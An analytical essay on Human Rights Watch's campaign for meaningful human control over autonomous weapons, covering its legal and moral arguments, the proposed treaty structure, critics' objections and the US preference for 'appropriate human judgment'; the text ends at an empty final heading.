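# Human Rights Watch and Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems

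## Fully autonomous weapons and the case for human control

Meaningful human control is a proposed legal standard for weapons. It would require people to decide when, where, how and against whom a weapon uses force, and their part in the decision would have to be more than a formality. Human Rights Watch (HRW), an international human rights organisation, has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty against weapons that do not meet this standard.

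Human Rights Watch's (HRW's) *Killer Robots* page defines an autonomous weapons system as one that selects and applies force to targets on the basis of sensor processing rather than human input. This definition covers equipment that navies have used for decades, such as the Phalanx, a gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles. The US Navy first installed it in 1980. HRW opposes a narrower category, the "fully autonomous weapon" or "killer robot", which selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. Diplomats call selection and engagement the weapon's critical functions. A Phalanx guarding a ship on the open sea can therefore be an autonomous weapons system without being a killer robot.

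HRW's arms division works on autonomous weapons with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Bonnie Docherty, who has posts at both, wrote their founding reports. Her colleague Mary Wareham was for years the global coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), a coalition that launched in London in April 2013. It had more than 60 member groups by 2016 (Human Rights Watch, 2016). Their main audience has been the diplomats of the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014.

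Much of the argument is based on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians and not to attack civilians. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm. Policing is governed by human rights law, which is stricter and allows officers to use lethal force only to protect life, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat.

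### From "the loop" to meaningful control

In November 2012, it was still mostly soldiers, roboticists and a few lawyers who discussed fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the subject to a wider public by calling for a preemptive ban. It sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input.

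Docherty recognised that the categories blur in the middle. She counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the operator might as well be absent, as when one person oversees a swarm of dozens of aircraft. She also quoted the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who said that the operator of C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx, has half a second to veto the machine and that few operators want to. She left the question of where acceptable supervision ends to "further study". Knowing that someone is in or on the loop does not establish whether that person makes any difference.

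The adjective "meaningful" came from Article 36, a small British group that works on legal controls over weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to the UK government, which had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors could be "entirely legal". The promise excluded very little, because some human always sets a weapon's mission parameters. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Under its minimum requirements, operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, a person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015)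 later added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer's instruction.

HRW adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" gradually. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) still wrote of a human "in the loop" in a review of US policy. In May 2014, Docherty used "meaningful human intervention" in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a report on policing and human rights. The same year, Steve Goose, then head of HRW's arms division, insisted on "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions" in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. HRW gave its full defence of the concept in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 16-page memorandum that it and the Harvard clinic addressed to CCW delegates in April 2016.

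The memorandum counts at least nine states that raised human control at the CCW's 2014 meeting of experts and at least 27 that did so in 2015. HRW presents the rise as growing support, which is partly fair, but a state could raise the concept without endorsing it. Israel, one of the 27, thought the requirement unnecessary. The footnotes also show, though HRW does not remark on it, that most of the states calling for a ban were not among those discussing human control. Of the nine that had called for a ban by November 2015, only Ecuador and the Holy See were among the 28 that had spoken of human control.

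### Dignity and moral judgment

HRW argues on moral grounds that a decision to kill requires "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. It doubts that any amount of data processing can produce this judgment. People also feel the seriousness of killing, which sometimes stops them. In HRW's view, letting a machine choose who dies violates the victim's dignity because the machine understands neither the value of a life nor its loss.

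Later in 2016, HRW's *Making the Case* answered sixteen objections from critics one by one. One critic it quotes argues that weapons should be judged by whether they can operate within IHL, with or without a human moral agent, rather than by morality. Others argue that robots' lack of emotion is an advantage, because soldiers attack civilians out of fear and anger. HRW grants that this has "some merit" but replies that robots would also lack compassion. It cites research on soldiers' deep resistance to killing, and adds that troops ordered to fire on their own people sometimes turn on their leader, which a dictator's robots would not do.

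The research HRW cites is mostly about reluctance to kill enemy combatants. HRW assumes the reluctance is stronger with civilians, which is reasonable, and openly calls this an assumption. Neither side had data on whether soldiers spare more civilians out of compassion than they kill out of fear and anger. The dignity claim doesn't need such data. If it is right, even a machine with a flawless record should not choose whom to kill, and no engineering advance could rebut that. The difficulty with the claim is that an artillery shell understands nothing either. HRW has to reply that a person made the decision to fire the shell, and the strength of that reply depends heavily on how closely the decision was tied to the particular attack.

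HRW grounds the moral claim in law through the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty applies. Critics regard the clause as a failsafe for rare gaps. HRW answers that fully autonomous weapons fall into such a gap, and offers polls as evidence of the public conscience. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56 percent opposed the weapons. In a 2013 US survey, 68 percent of those with a view were opposed, and among active-duty military personnel the figure was 73 percent. The 2015 sample is small for 54 countries, which makes it weak evidence of a global public conscience, though the opposition among US military personnel is striking.

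### Distinction and proportionality

The legal argument starts from how people apply the laws of war in practice. Fighters in modern wars often wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians means judging intentions from tone of voice, expression or posture. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably recognize a family, while a sensor might register one person charging and two more with weapons. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the standard is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and the answer can change if a school bus turns into the street.

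The strongest reply is that machines will improve and may eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. According to HRW, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that roboticists could in theory build systems with near-human judgment and sensors that interpret complex situations. Another critic quoted in *Making the Case* has "no question" that a weapon could calculate the likely harm to civilians around a target. Some uses, such as robotic submarines or strikes on isolated targets in the desert, hardly raise the problem.

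HRW answers the technical point by arguing that even a machine that could measure both civilian harm and military advantage would still have to weigh one against the other, an ethical judgment with no formula. It answers the argument about lawful use in the desert by citing cluster munitions, whose defenders also described lawful uses in empty country before armies fired them into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison is a good argument about what militaries do with weapons once they own them, but a weaker one for a total ban over tight regulation. HRW's position has since shifted, and the coalition it helped found now asks for a treaty that would "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons.

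The prediction that machines cannot do this dates from 2012 to 2016, and software that interprets speech and images has improved greatly since. *Shaking the Foundations* conceded that "it is impossible to know where science will lead" and relied on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is serious and irreversible. Human Rights Watch also never compares error rates. It measures machines against good human judgment, when the relevant comparison is with the judgment of actual soldiers who are tired and under fire.

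Article 36 made a version of the argument that better sensors would not weaken. The British doctrine note had called proportionality "difficult for a machine to solve", which implies that a solution exists. Article 36 argued that nobody can say when civilian harm becomes excessive relative to military advantage. Individuals make moral judgments about it, others dispute them, and the law develops out of the dispute. If machines made those judgments, Article 36 argued, the character of the law would change, however well the machines performed. Whether that change would be so bad is open to argument.

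### Accountability

HRW uses the term "accountability gap" for cases in which a weapon does something unlawful and no person can fairly be held liable. Docherty's clinic and HRW developed the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). A crime requires an act and a guilty mind. A robot can commit the act but cannot have a guilty mind, and punishing it would be pointless. The person who deployed the robot is directly liable only if he or she intended to commit a crime by deploying it.

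The remaining option is command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. HRW finds four obstacles to applying it. First, the robot has no intent, so it has committed no crime for which the commander could be liable. Second, the commander may have had no reason to expect the act. Third, the commander could not punish the robot and might be too slow to stop it. Fourth, the doctrine requires effective control, which the commander may lose if the machine acts too fast or the communications link fails. Civil suits are little more promising, at least in the United States, where the military and its contractors have wide immunity in wartime.

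Critics respond that commanders are already liable. A critic in *Making the Case* argues that a human can still be responsible for what a weapon does even when no human takes part in a particular engagement. Human Rights Watch replies that commanders would rarely intend a weapon's unlawful acts and might not foresee them, so most cases would escape liability. A harsher objection is that it would be wrong to give up a real reduction in battlefield deaths just to ensure that someone can always be blamed. The organization answers that accountability is itself a legal obligation, since states have a duty to prosecute war crimes and victims have a right to a remedy.

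The accountability gap is real but smaller than the name suggests. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch accepts that a commander who recklessly deployed a weapon, knowing it might attack civilians, would probably be liable. In *Mind the Gap*, it accepts that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. The remaining gap is in personal criminal liability for harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Human soldiers also cause such harm by honest mistake, and no one goes to prison for it. The memorandum offers a neat solution. If the law required meaningful human control, a commander who used a weapon without it would commit an offence whether or not the attack turned out to be unlawful, because the offence would be the commander's choice to use the weapon that way.

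### Necessary, or enough?

The memorandum conflates two claims, that human control is necessary for moral judgment, lawful targeting and liability, and that it is enough to secure them. HRW often describes the effects of control modestly, writing that it would "facilitate" compliance and "promote" accountability. Elsewhere it writes that control "guarantees" that human judgment informs the decision and would "ensure" that someone could be punished, which are stronger claims.

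Human control is not enough to ensure lawful conduct, since people in full command of their weapons commit war crimes. They also make terrible mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with the highly automated Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. The cause remains in dispute, but Pentagon investigators thought stress on the crew may have played a significant role. Cases like this one don't refute the claim that human control is necessary for lawful conduct, and the campaign's argument depends on that claim.

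Some critics accept that human control is necessary but say that control at the design and deployment stages is enough, because the weapon will then behave predictably. HRW denies this. Large programs interact in ways nobody tested, systems that learn will change, and a commander who releases a weapon has not assessed the circumstances it will meet a day later. HRW therefore insists on human control over individual attacks. The argument from unpredictability weakens as the setting gets simpler, and HRW itself recommends automatic systems for missile defence on the ground that they are more predictable. The case for human control over a predictable weapon in an empty sea must therefore rest mostly on the moral argument.

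HRW acknowledges that requiring meaningful human control amounts to banning fully autonomous weapons, since these are defined as weapons without such control. The scope of the rule therefore depends on what "meaningful" covers, and the memorandum gives little detail on that beyond individual attacks and the critical functions. The campaign later specified decision-making, technological and operational components for the standard.

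### Precedents in law

HRW acknowledges in its memorandum that no arms treaty had used the phrase "meaningful human control" by 2016, but it argues that earlier treaties already contained the idea. Its best evidence comes from treaties on mines. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off. It permits command-detonated mines, even if the explosive is identical, because a person decides whether to fire them. For example, a soldier may fire a Claymore mine by remote control after looking at who is there.

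The precedent of mines is close to the case of a weapon that fires on a sensor reading, but a mine cannot discriminate at all, while an autonomous weapon would discriminate to some degree, and the dispute is over how well. The 1997 treaty also does not ban victim-activated anti-vehicle mines. If lack of human control had been the whole objection, states would have banned those too. The harm that antipersonnel mines were doing to civilians counted for at least as much. The 1907 rule limits how long a weapon may run unattended, so it is closer to regulation than to a ban.

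Biological and chemical weapons fit the case for human control less closely. In 1969 the UN General Assembly condemned their use by 80 votes to 3, partly because their effects are "often uncontrollable and unpredictable". But HRW concedes that a person picks the time and first target of a gas attack. The attacker loses control over how the gas spreads afterwards, whereas a fully autonomous weapon may produce quite a contained blast but hit a target that no person chose.

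HRW then turns to cases where control determines who is liable. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on Nicaragua's complaint that the United States was behind the contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them and, Nicaragua alleged, selected their targets. The court held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' own violations because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 2007 the court confirmed that the test requires such control over each operation, and that overall direction is not enough. HRW sees a parallel with its demand for control over individual attacks, which holds on that point but is otherwise distant. The test determines when a state is responsible for other people's conduct, so it does not cover an army's use of its own weapons, as HRW's concession about state responsibility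 in *Mind the Gap* implies. The test also does not require anyone to exercise control. A state that controls its proxies less escapes liability more easily, which is the opposite of what the campaign wants.

Command responsibility also makes control a condition of liability, and the Rwanda tribunal called the "material ability to control the actions of subordinates" its touchstone. But a commander has that ability even over troops who decide for themselves when to shoot. The doctrine accepts delegation as long as the superior can prevent or punish crimes. It therefore gives little support to a rule that a human must control every attack, and HRW had argued a year earlier that the doctrine is poorly suited to weapons.

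International environmental law is HRW's only example in which control is a positive duty. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution. HRW wants a duty of the same legal form, a standing obligation that applies before anything has gone wrong. But the content of the pollution duty is very different from control over weapons, because a state meets it through legislation, monitoring and enforcement, and no official has to approve each discharge.

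## Meaningful human control and its three components

Docherty set out what makes human control meaningful in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which she prepared with her students at the Harvard clinic. By then diplomats and outside experts had drawn up many lists of what control requires, and she sorted the recurring items into three groups. Decision-making components concern what the operator knows and has time to consider. Technological components are features built into the weapon. Operational components restrict where, when and against what it may be used. Docherty added a set of frequently asked questions under the same title in February 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* gave a longer defence that October.

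### What each component contributes

The decision-making components are understanding the surroundings, understanding the weapon and having time to deliberate. An officer who does not know that there is a clinic behind a fuel depot cannot weigh the civilian harm of attacking the depot. An officer who knows about the clinic, but not that the weapon will attack any large warm vehicle, cannot tell that the ambulances are at risk. An officer with two seconds to decide has no time to use either piece of knowledge. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Statement on Box V* (2026) still calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of control. "Functional" is a sensible qualifier, since few operators could follow the mathematics of a trained neural network, but most could learn where it tends to go wrong.

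Among the technological components, Docherty puts predictability and reliability first. She takes the definitions from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Predictability is the degree to which a weapon operates as people expect, and reliability is how consistently it performs. A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. For example, a sensor that mistakes every tractor for a tank is consistent, but it will surprise any user who does not know about the fault. The weapon should also send the operator relevant information and let the operator intervene after activation, for example to abort an attack if civilians enter the area or soldiers surrender.

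The operational components limit how long the weapon runs, the size and nature of the area where it operates, the type of target, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force. These limits reduce what can go wrong after the last human decision, mainly by making the information behind that decision less likely to go out of date. They do not add to the operator's knowledge or improve the machine.

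Docherty writes that no component is sufficient alone. An abort button is useless to an operator whose screen shows nothing, and a thorough briefing does not help much if the weapon then searches for targets for a week. She adds that the components often work together, and leaves the question of which ones a treaty should require to further study. So the paper does not settle how far a strength in one component can make up for a weakness in another.

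HRW also looked for support outside weapons law. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* draws on a Harvard survey of 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and civil society, 64 percent of which included human control of technology. This support is weak because a company can promise to keep people in control of its software without taking a view on how long a munition may search for tanks.

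### An illustration

In a hypothetical case, an operator checks an area, finds no civilians and immediately releases a munition that will search for and attack armoured vehicles. A bus is 10 km from the edge of the area and driving towards it at 30 km/h, so it will arrive in 20 minutes. If the search lasts 60 minutes, the operator's finding may be false for the last 40. If it lasts 5 minutes, the bus is still 7.5 km away when the search ends. The operator has the same information and uses the same munition in both cases.

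In general, the finding holds while the delay before launch plus the search time is shorter than the time the nearest approaching civilian takes to reach the area. The same bus can therefore enter the area before even a 5-minute search ends if the operator enlarges the area or launches late.

| Search | Bus arrives, counted from launch | Time the bus may be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
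| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | none |
| 5 minutes, with the edge of the area 8 km nearer the bus | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes, with launch 18 minutes after the check | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

The rule does not help a family in a cellar if the operator failed to notice them. They are in danger from the start, and only a better understanding of the environment would protect them.

The target type matters too. A munition that recognises armour well will not aim at a bus, while one set to attack any large vehicle might. But even a munition with a narrow target type may strike a tank just as a bus passes. The attack could then be disproportionate although the munition worked as intended.

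The ability to abort can make a longer search acceptable. If the munition sends back video, the operator can call off the attack when a bus appears. That requires a working radio link, an operator who stays alert for an hour and does not simply trust the machine, and enough time to abort between target selection and impact.

Human Rights Watch made the last point in May 2025, in a statement on the draft text under discussion in Geneva. It said that the control a "kill switch" gives depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that the control provided by limits set in advance depends on how good the limits are and how far ahead they were set. HRW accepted that control need not be absolute, but it wanted people to exercise it "at the time of attack, not long before", because civilian harm and military advantage can both change quickly.

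HRW did not specify how long "long before" is, and the illustration suggests that no single limit would suit every setting. Twenty minutes is too long beside a busy road but might be harmless in mid-ocean. HRW is wary of this reasoning. It argued that the level of human control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around", and warned that weapons meant for empty places end up in towns. The warning is fair, but control cannot be independent of context when the campaign's own list includes the nature and size of the area.

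### From a ban to a treaty with three kinds of rule

In 2016 Human Rights Watch treated human control and a ban as two forms of the same rule. The components made the two no longer equivalent, because several of them describe how someone uses a weapon rather than the weapon itself. The munition in the illustration may be under meaningful control in a 5-minute search but not in a 60-minute one, and a list of prohibited weapons cannot account for that difference.

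Docherty's proposed treaty would cover every autonomous weapons system but would restrict only some of them. It has three parts:

- **A general obligation** to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It regulates conduct, so the drafters need not guess what engineers will invent, and it applies to policing as well as war.
- **Prohibitions** on developing, producing or using systems that are unacceptable by their nature, whatever the manner of use.
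- **Positive obligations** for all other systems that select and engage targets. States might have to ensure that operators understand a system before they activate it, that it meets minimum standards of predictability, or that it stays within limits of time and area.

HRW finds the same structure in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians. Article 48 states the principle of distinction, Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take.

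One of the prohibitions covers systems that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Docherty's examples are systems too complex for their users to understand and systems whose critical settings can change without human authorisation. The FAQ adds systems "that apply force based on machine learning", which would be very broad if it meant every weapon with a trained image recogniser. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* proposes a narrower ban on complex systems whose learning algorithms produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects. This test is better because a simple program in a chaotic setting can also surprise its users, while a trained program with a single narrow task may not.

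The FAQ denies that the positive obligations would weaken the ban. Docherty argues that they create no exceptions for prohibited weapons and fill a gap by regulating weapons that are acceptable only in some uses. This is right as a matter of drafting, but in practice a state that wants to keep a weapon will argue that it should be regulated, not prohibited. The same state would have argued under the 2016 formula that its weapon was not fully autonomous, so the campaign has probably not lost much.

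### Systems that target people

Docherty also proposed a ban on systems that select and engage people, "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". In November 2019 she wrote only that the treaty "could" include such a ban. Three months later the FAQ listed it as one of two main prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) repeats the demand.

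Such a system works from a target profile, a set of data such as weight, heat or sound that represents a human being. The campaign holds that killing people because they match a profile violates their dignity. It also fears discrimination, because programmers could use age, gender or race as a marker, or a biased algorithm could unintentionally have the same effect.

This ban shows a limit of the concept. Under the component approach, control can be meaningful even if nobody chose the particular target. The operator in the illustration sets the area, the duration and the target type, and may never see the tank. HRW had argued from human dignity that a person must decide whether a particular individual should die. The campaign has in effect kept that requirement when the targets are people and dropped it when they are objects. If so, meaningful human control does not satisfy the dignity argument,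 which needs a separate rule.

The distinction between people and objects is also less clear than it seems. An armoured vehicle has a crew, and a munition that recognises the vehicle by its heat kills them without anyone having chosen them. The campaign's ban depends on what the target profile represents, not on who dies. There is a good reason for this, because a tank is a military object while a warm body could be anyone's. But that reason comes from the rule of distinction, and it doesn't explain why the crew's dignity counts for less than an infantryman's.

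### Missile-defence guns and fire-and-forget missiles

The FAQ applies the standard to the Phalanx and to Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Both fall within the treaty's scope, but Docherty thinks they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". A Phalanx crew has almost no time to deliberate or to override the gun once a missile appears, so it makes its real decision when it switches the gun on. The case for control rests on the other components. The gun is predictable, fires at munitions, and works in the relatively controlled space around a ship.

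This is a reasonable result, though it can leave almost no time to deliberate at the moment of firing. It also fits awkwardly with HRW's later insistence on control at the time of attack, unless the "attack" includes the whole time the gun is on.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defences of this kind. They also noted that the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing the pilots. A rule that a system may fire only at missiles protects pilots only if the system can tell a missile from an aircraft.

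A fire-and-forget missile, which nobody can recall after launch, is harder to classify. If the pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and the missile homes in on it, a human has determined the target and the treaty would not apply. If the missile finds its own target after launch, the treaty would apply, and several components of human control are weak. The pilot may have had seconds to decide, may have relied entirely on sensors because the enemy was beyond visual range, and cannot intervene. But the flight is short and the pilot knows how the missile behaves. Horowitz and Scharre consider a trained operator's knowledge of what a weapon will do enough for effective control.

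Not everyone would have agreed that the missile was under meaningful human control. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, named the ability to abort an attack rapidly as a minimum condition of control. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. Docherty avoids their objection by treating intervention as one component among several, but as a result her list does not determine which weapons meet the standard.

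### The charge of vagueness

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the standard could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and merely shift the argument to the meaning of "meaningful". They proposed three elements of their own: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the standard, also write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that its content is far from settled even among those who favour it.

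The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof doubted that more lists of elements would help. She wrote that one state might require human approval of every action, another might accept a veto, and a third might count the original programming as control. If states adopted the elements proposed by Horowitz and Scharre, they would then dispute what "informed" and "sufficient" mean. But Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, also saw an advantage in imprecision, because states often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. The existing ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons is just as vague. When campaigners said that it already outlawed antipersonnel mines, the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not inherently indiscriminate. Her example also shows the weakness of vague rules, since it took a specific treaty in 1997 to ban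 the mines, and only for the states that joined it.

Docherty replies in the FAQ that law often relies on such standards. Command responsibility requires "effective command and control", and courts, commentators and governments clarify terms of this kind over time. This is true, but the process is slow. The International Court of Justice took 21 years to spell out that its "effective control" test applied to each operation, whereas a commander with a new weapon needs an answer before launch.

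Numerical limits would help, and they have a precedent in the 1907 convention on sea mines, which required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their operator's control. Lawyers have also tried to turn the standard into a test. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes assessing weapons by time, geography and discernment. The lists overlap so much that people disagree less about what belongs on them than about how much of each item is enough.

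Another objection, made in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, is that the standard is redundant because the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects.

The best answer comes from Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), they accept that the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that work remains to be done, and that drawing the line will be a political choice. They add that existing law is also open-ended. IHL requires human judgment about each "attack", but no rule fixes how large an area or how long a period one attack may cover. If a weapon can strike scattered targets for days, its owner may call the whole campaign a single attack and make a single legal judgment.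 Every rule would still formally apply, but nobody would have considered the particular strikes. Requiring control at the tactical level, attack by attack, is meant to prevent this. The requirement adds a limit that existing law does not clearly impose, although someone must still decide where an attack ends.

The researcher Merel Ekelhof questioned whether these writers were focusing on the right person. Her post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on an overcast night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot, who does not gather intelligence or analyse the law, flies to the release area, presses a switch to drop a satellite-guided bomb at about the moment the computer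 suggests, and probably never sees the compound. Ekelhof concluded that control is distributed among many people, and that one should ask how the military as an organisation controls its targeting decisions. Her article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

HRW responded to the general point in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*. It argued that the general obligation covers the use of force, not a particular device, and so applies to algorithmic decisions throughout the targeting process and reflects how many people and technologies share those decisions. This reply works for the general obligation but less well for the decision-making components, which still describe what "the human operator" should know. Roff and Moyes had allowed for different people to act at different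 stages, and placed control before, during and after the use of force. Roff later wrote for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that human control means the wider structures people create to manage war.

Yet Roff and Moyes also say that orders from the operational level, above the tactical, cannot by themselves provide control over an attack, and the staff Ekelhof describes approved the compound at that level. Read strictly, an ordinary bombing raid might fail their test. It makes more sense to ask whether someone judged this particular attack than which headquarters that person worked at. The F-16 mission then passes, because people chose the compound and assessed the likely harm. A weapon sent to find compounds by itself would not pass as easily, even if many officers had signed the order.

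Crootof also warned that a strict reading of meaningful human control could lead to more deaths, a problem that a sharper definition would not solve. If control required full awareness of the target area and a means to abort, it might rule out some precision-guided weapons and push commanders towards piloted bombers, which are more dangerous for aircrew and civilians. She therefore wanted distinction, proportionality and precautions to be minimum requirements that no interpretation of human control could weaken.

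The other problem concerns HRW's 2016 claim that requiring control would close the accountability gap. Crootof imagined an operator who makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested and largely predictable system, which then does something unforeseen and seriously violates IHL. International criminal law requires wilful action, so nobody is criminally liable. HRW's proposed offence of using a weapon without control would not cover this operator either, because the operator had control. For such cases, Crootof proposed a regime of "war torts" under which victims could receive compensation.

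## "Appropriate human judgment" and the dispute over wording

The United States and Israel agree that people should stay responsible for the use of force, but they prefer "appropriate human judgment" to "meaningful human control" as the standard. The American version comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, weapon designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if the military need is urgent.

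The directive does not fix how much judgment is appropriate. The United States defended this in an August 2018 working paper for the CCW's experts, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. On this view, people exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and they need not steer it by hand. The paper's example of an operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends is awkward for supporters of "control", because that operator may have complete control of the weapon while exercising hardly any judgment.

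Israel has gone further, according to Human Rights Watch, telling the CCW that a requirement of meaningful control is unnecessary because people already exercise appropriate judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon. An engineer can judge how well a sensor recognises tanks, but cannot judge whether destroying one particular tank is worth the danger to the family in the house beside it. If someone weighs that question at deployment, Israel's position is closer to HRW's than it sounds. Otherwise, the judgment exercised during design and testing leaves the question unanswered.

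### The case for flexibility

A rule strict enough for a weapon in a city would make a ship's missile defence useless, because no crew can deliberate over each incoming missile. The word "appropriate" avoids this problem by letting the requirement vary. The campaign's list of components also allows some variation, since tight limits on area and target type can make up for a lack of time. Unlike the word "appropriate", the list specifies what has to be traded off.

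Automation can also be more precise than the person it replaces. A homing missile steers itself instead of relying on the person who fired it, and it hits the chosen target more often as a result. This example supports automated guidance more than automated choice of target, but the United States has made the broader claim too. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that the proper use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification.

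Russia also holds that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but said that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains a machine transcript of the meeting. A government can therefore accept the word "control" and still reject any common standard for it.

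HRW and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic answered the argument about existing law before the CCW's previous Review Conference. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, the clinic's 2021 briefing paper, argues that states need a new treaty to clarify the law. The case for clarification is good where the law is open-ended, as it is on the area and duration that a single "attack" may cover. It is weaker where states break law that is already clear.

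HRW and the clinic also reviewed the revised US directive in 2023 and did not accept it as a substitute for a treaty. The directive binds only the US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it. It still has practical force because it applies to the military with the world's largest budget and is backed by review procedures, and there is not yet a treaty on autonomous weapons to compare it with.

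### Judgment without control

HRW conceded in 2016 that the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" "seems to aim at the same idea" as its own. It preferred "control" because it considered the word more likely to ensure that people can reverse a machine's decision on a particular attack. Judgment can end when a weapon is launched, but control suggests that people can still act afterward. The argument for "meaningful" over "appropriate" is that meaningful control must be more than nominal, while the appropriate level of judgment in some settings might be very little.

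Suppose a commander learns that an enemy has parked three missile launchers in a wood. She studies recent images, finds no civilians and takes legal advice. She then launches a munition she knows well to search the wood for up to 20 minutes. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so she cannot call it off. Ten minutes later, while the munition is still searching, a camera on a distant hill shows that the crews have fled and that villagers are draining fuel from the launchers.

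Her decision meets the American standard because she exercised careful judgment on the information she had. IHL also assesses commanders on what they knew at the time. The attack looks deficient by HRW's reason for choosing the word "control", because she could not reverse it. But the ability to intervene is only one of several components on the campaign's list, and the small area, short search and narrow target type all count in her favour. A gun crew cannot call back an artillery shell either, and HRW does not propose to ban artillery.

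The two standards therefore differ less on whether she is to blame than on what her superiors must consider before the next launch. If the standard is control, they would have to consider a shorter search, a jam-resistant link or a munition that shuts itself down sooner. If it is appropriate judgment, they might consider the same changes, but they could also conclude that her judgment was sound and leave the weapon as it is.

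The American example is the reverse case, in which an operator who approves everything has plenty of control but uses almost no judgment. HRW can reply that such control is not meaningful, and Article 36 had made the same complaint about pressing a button on a computer's instruction. A standard that named both control and judgment would cover both cases without depending so heavily on the word "meaningful".

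### The compromise wording

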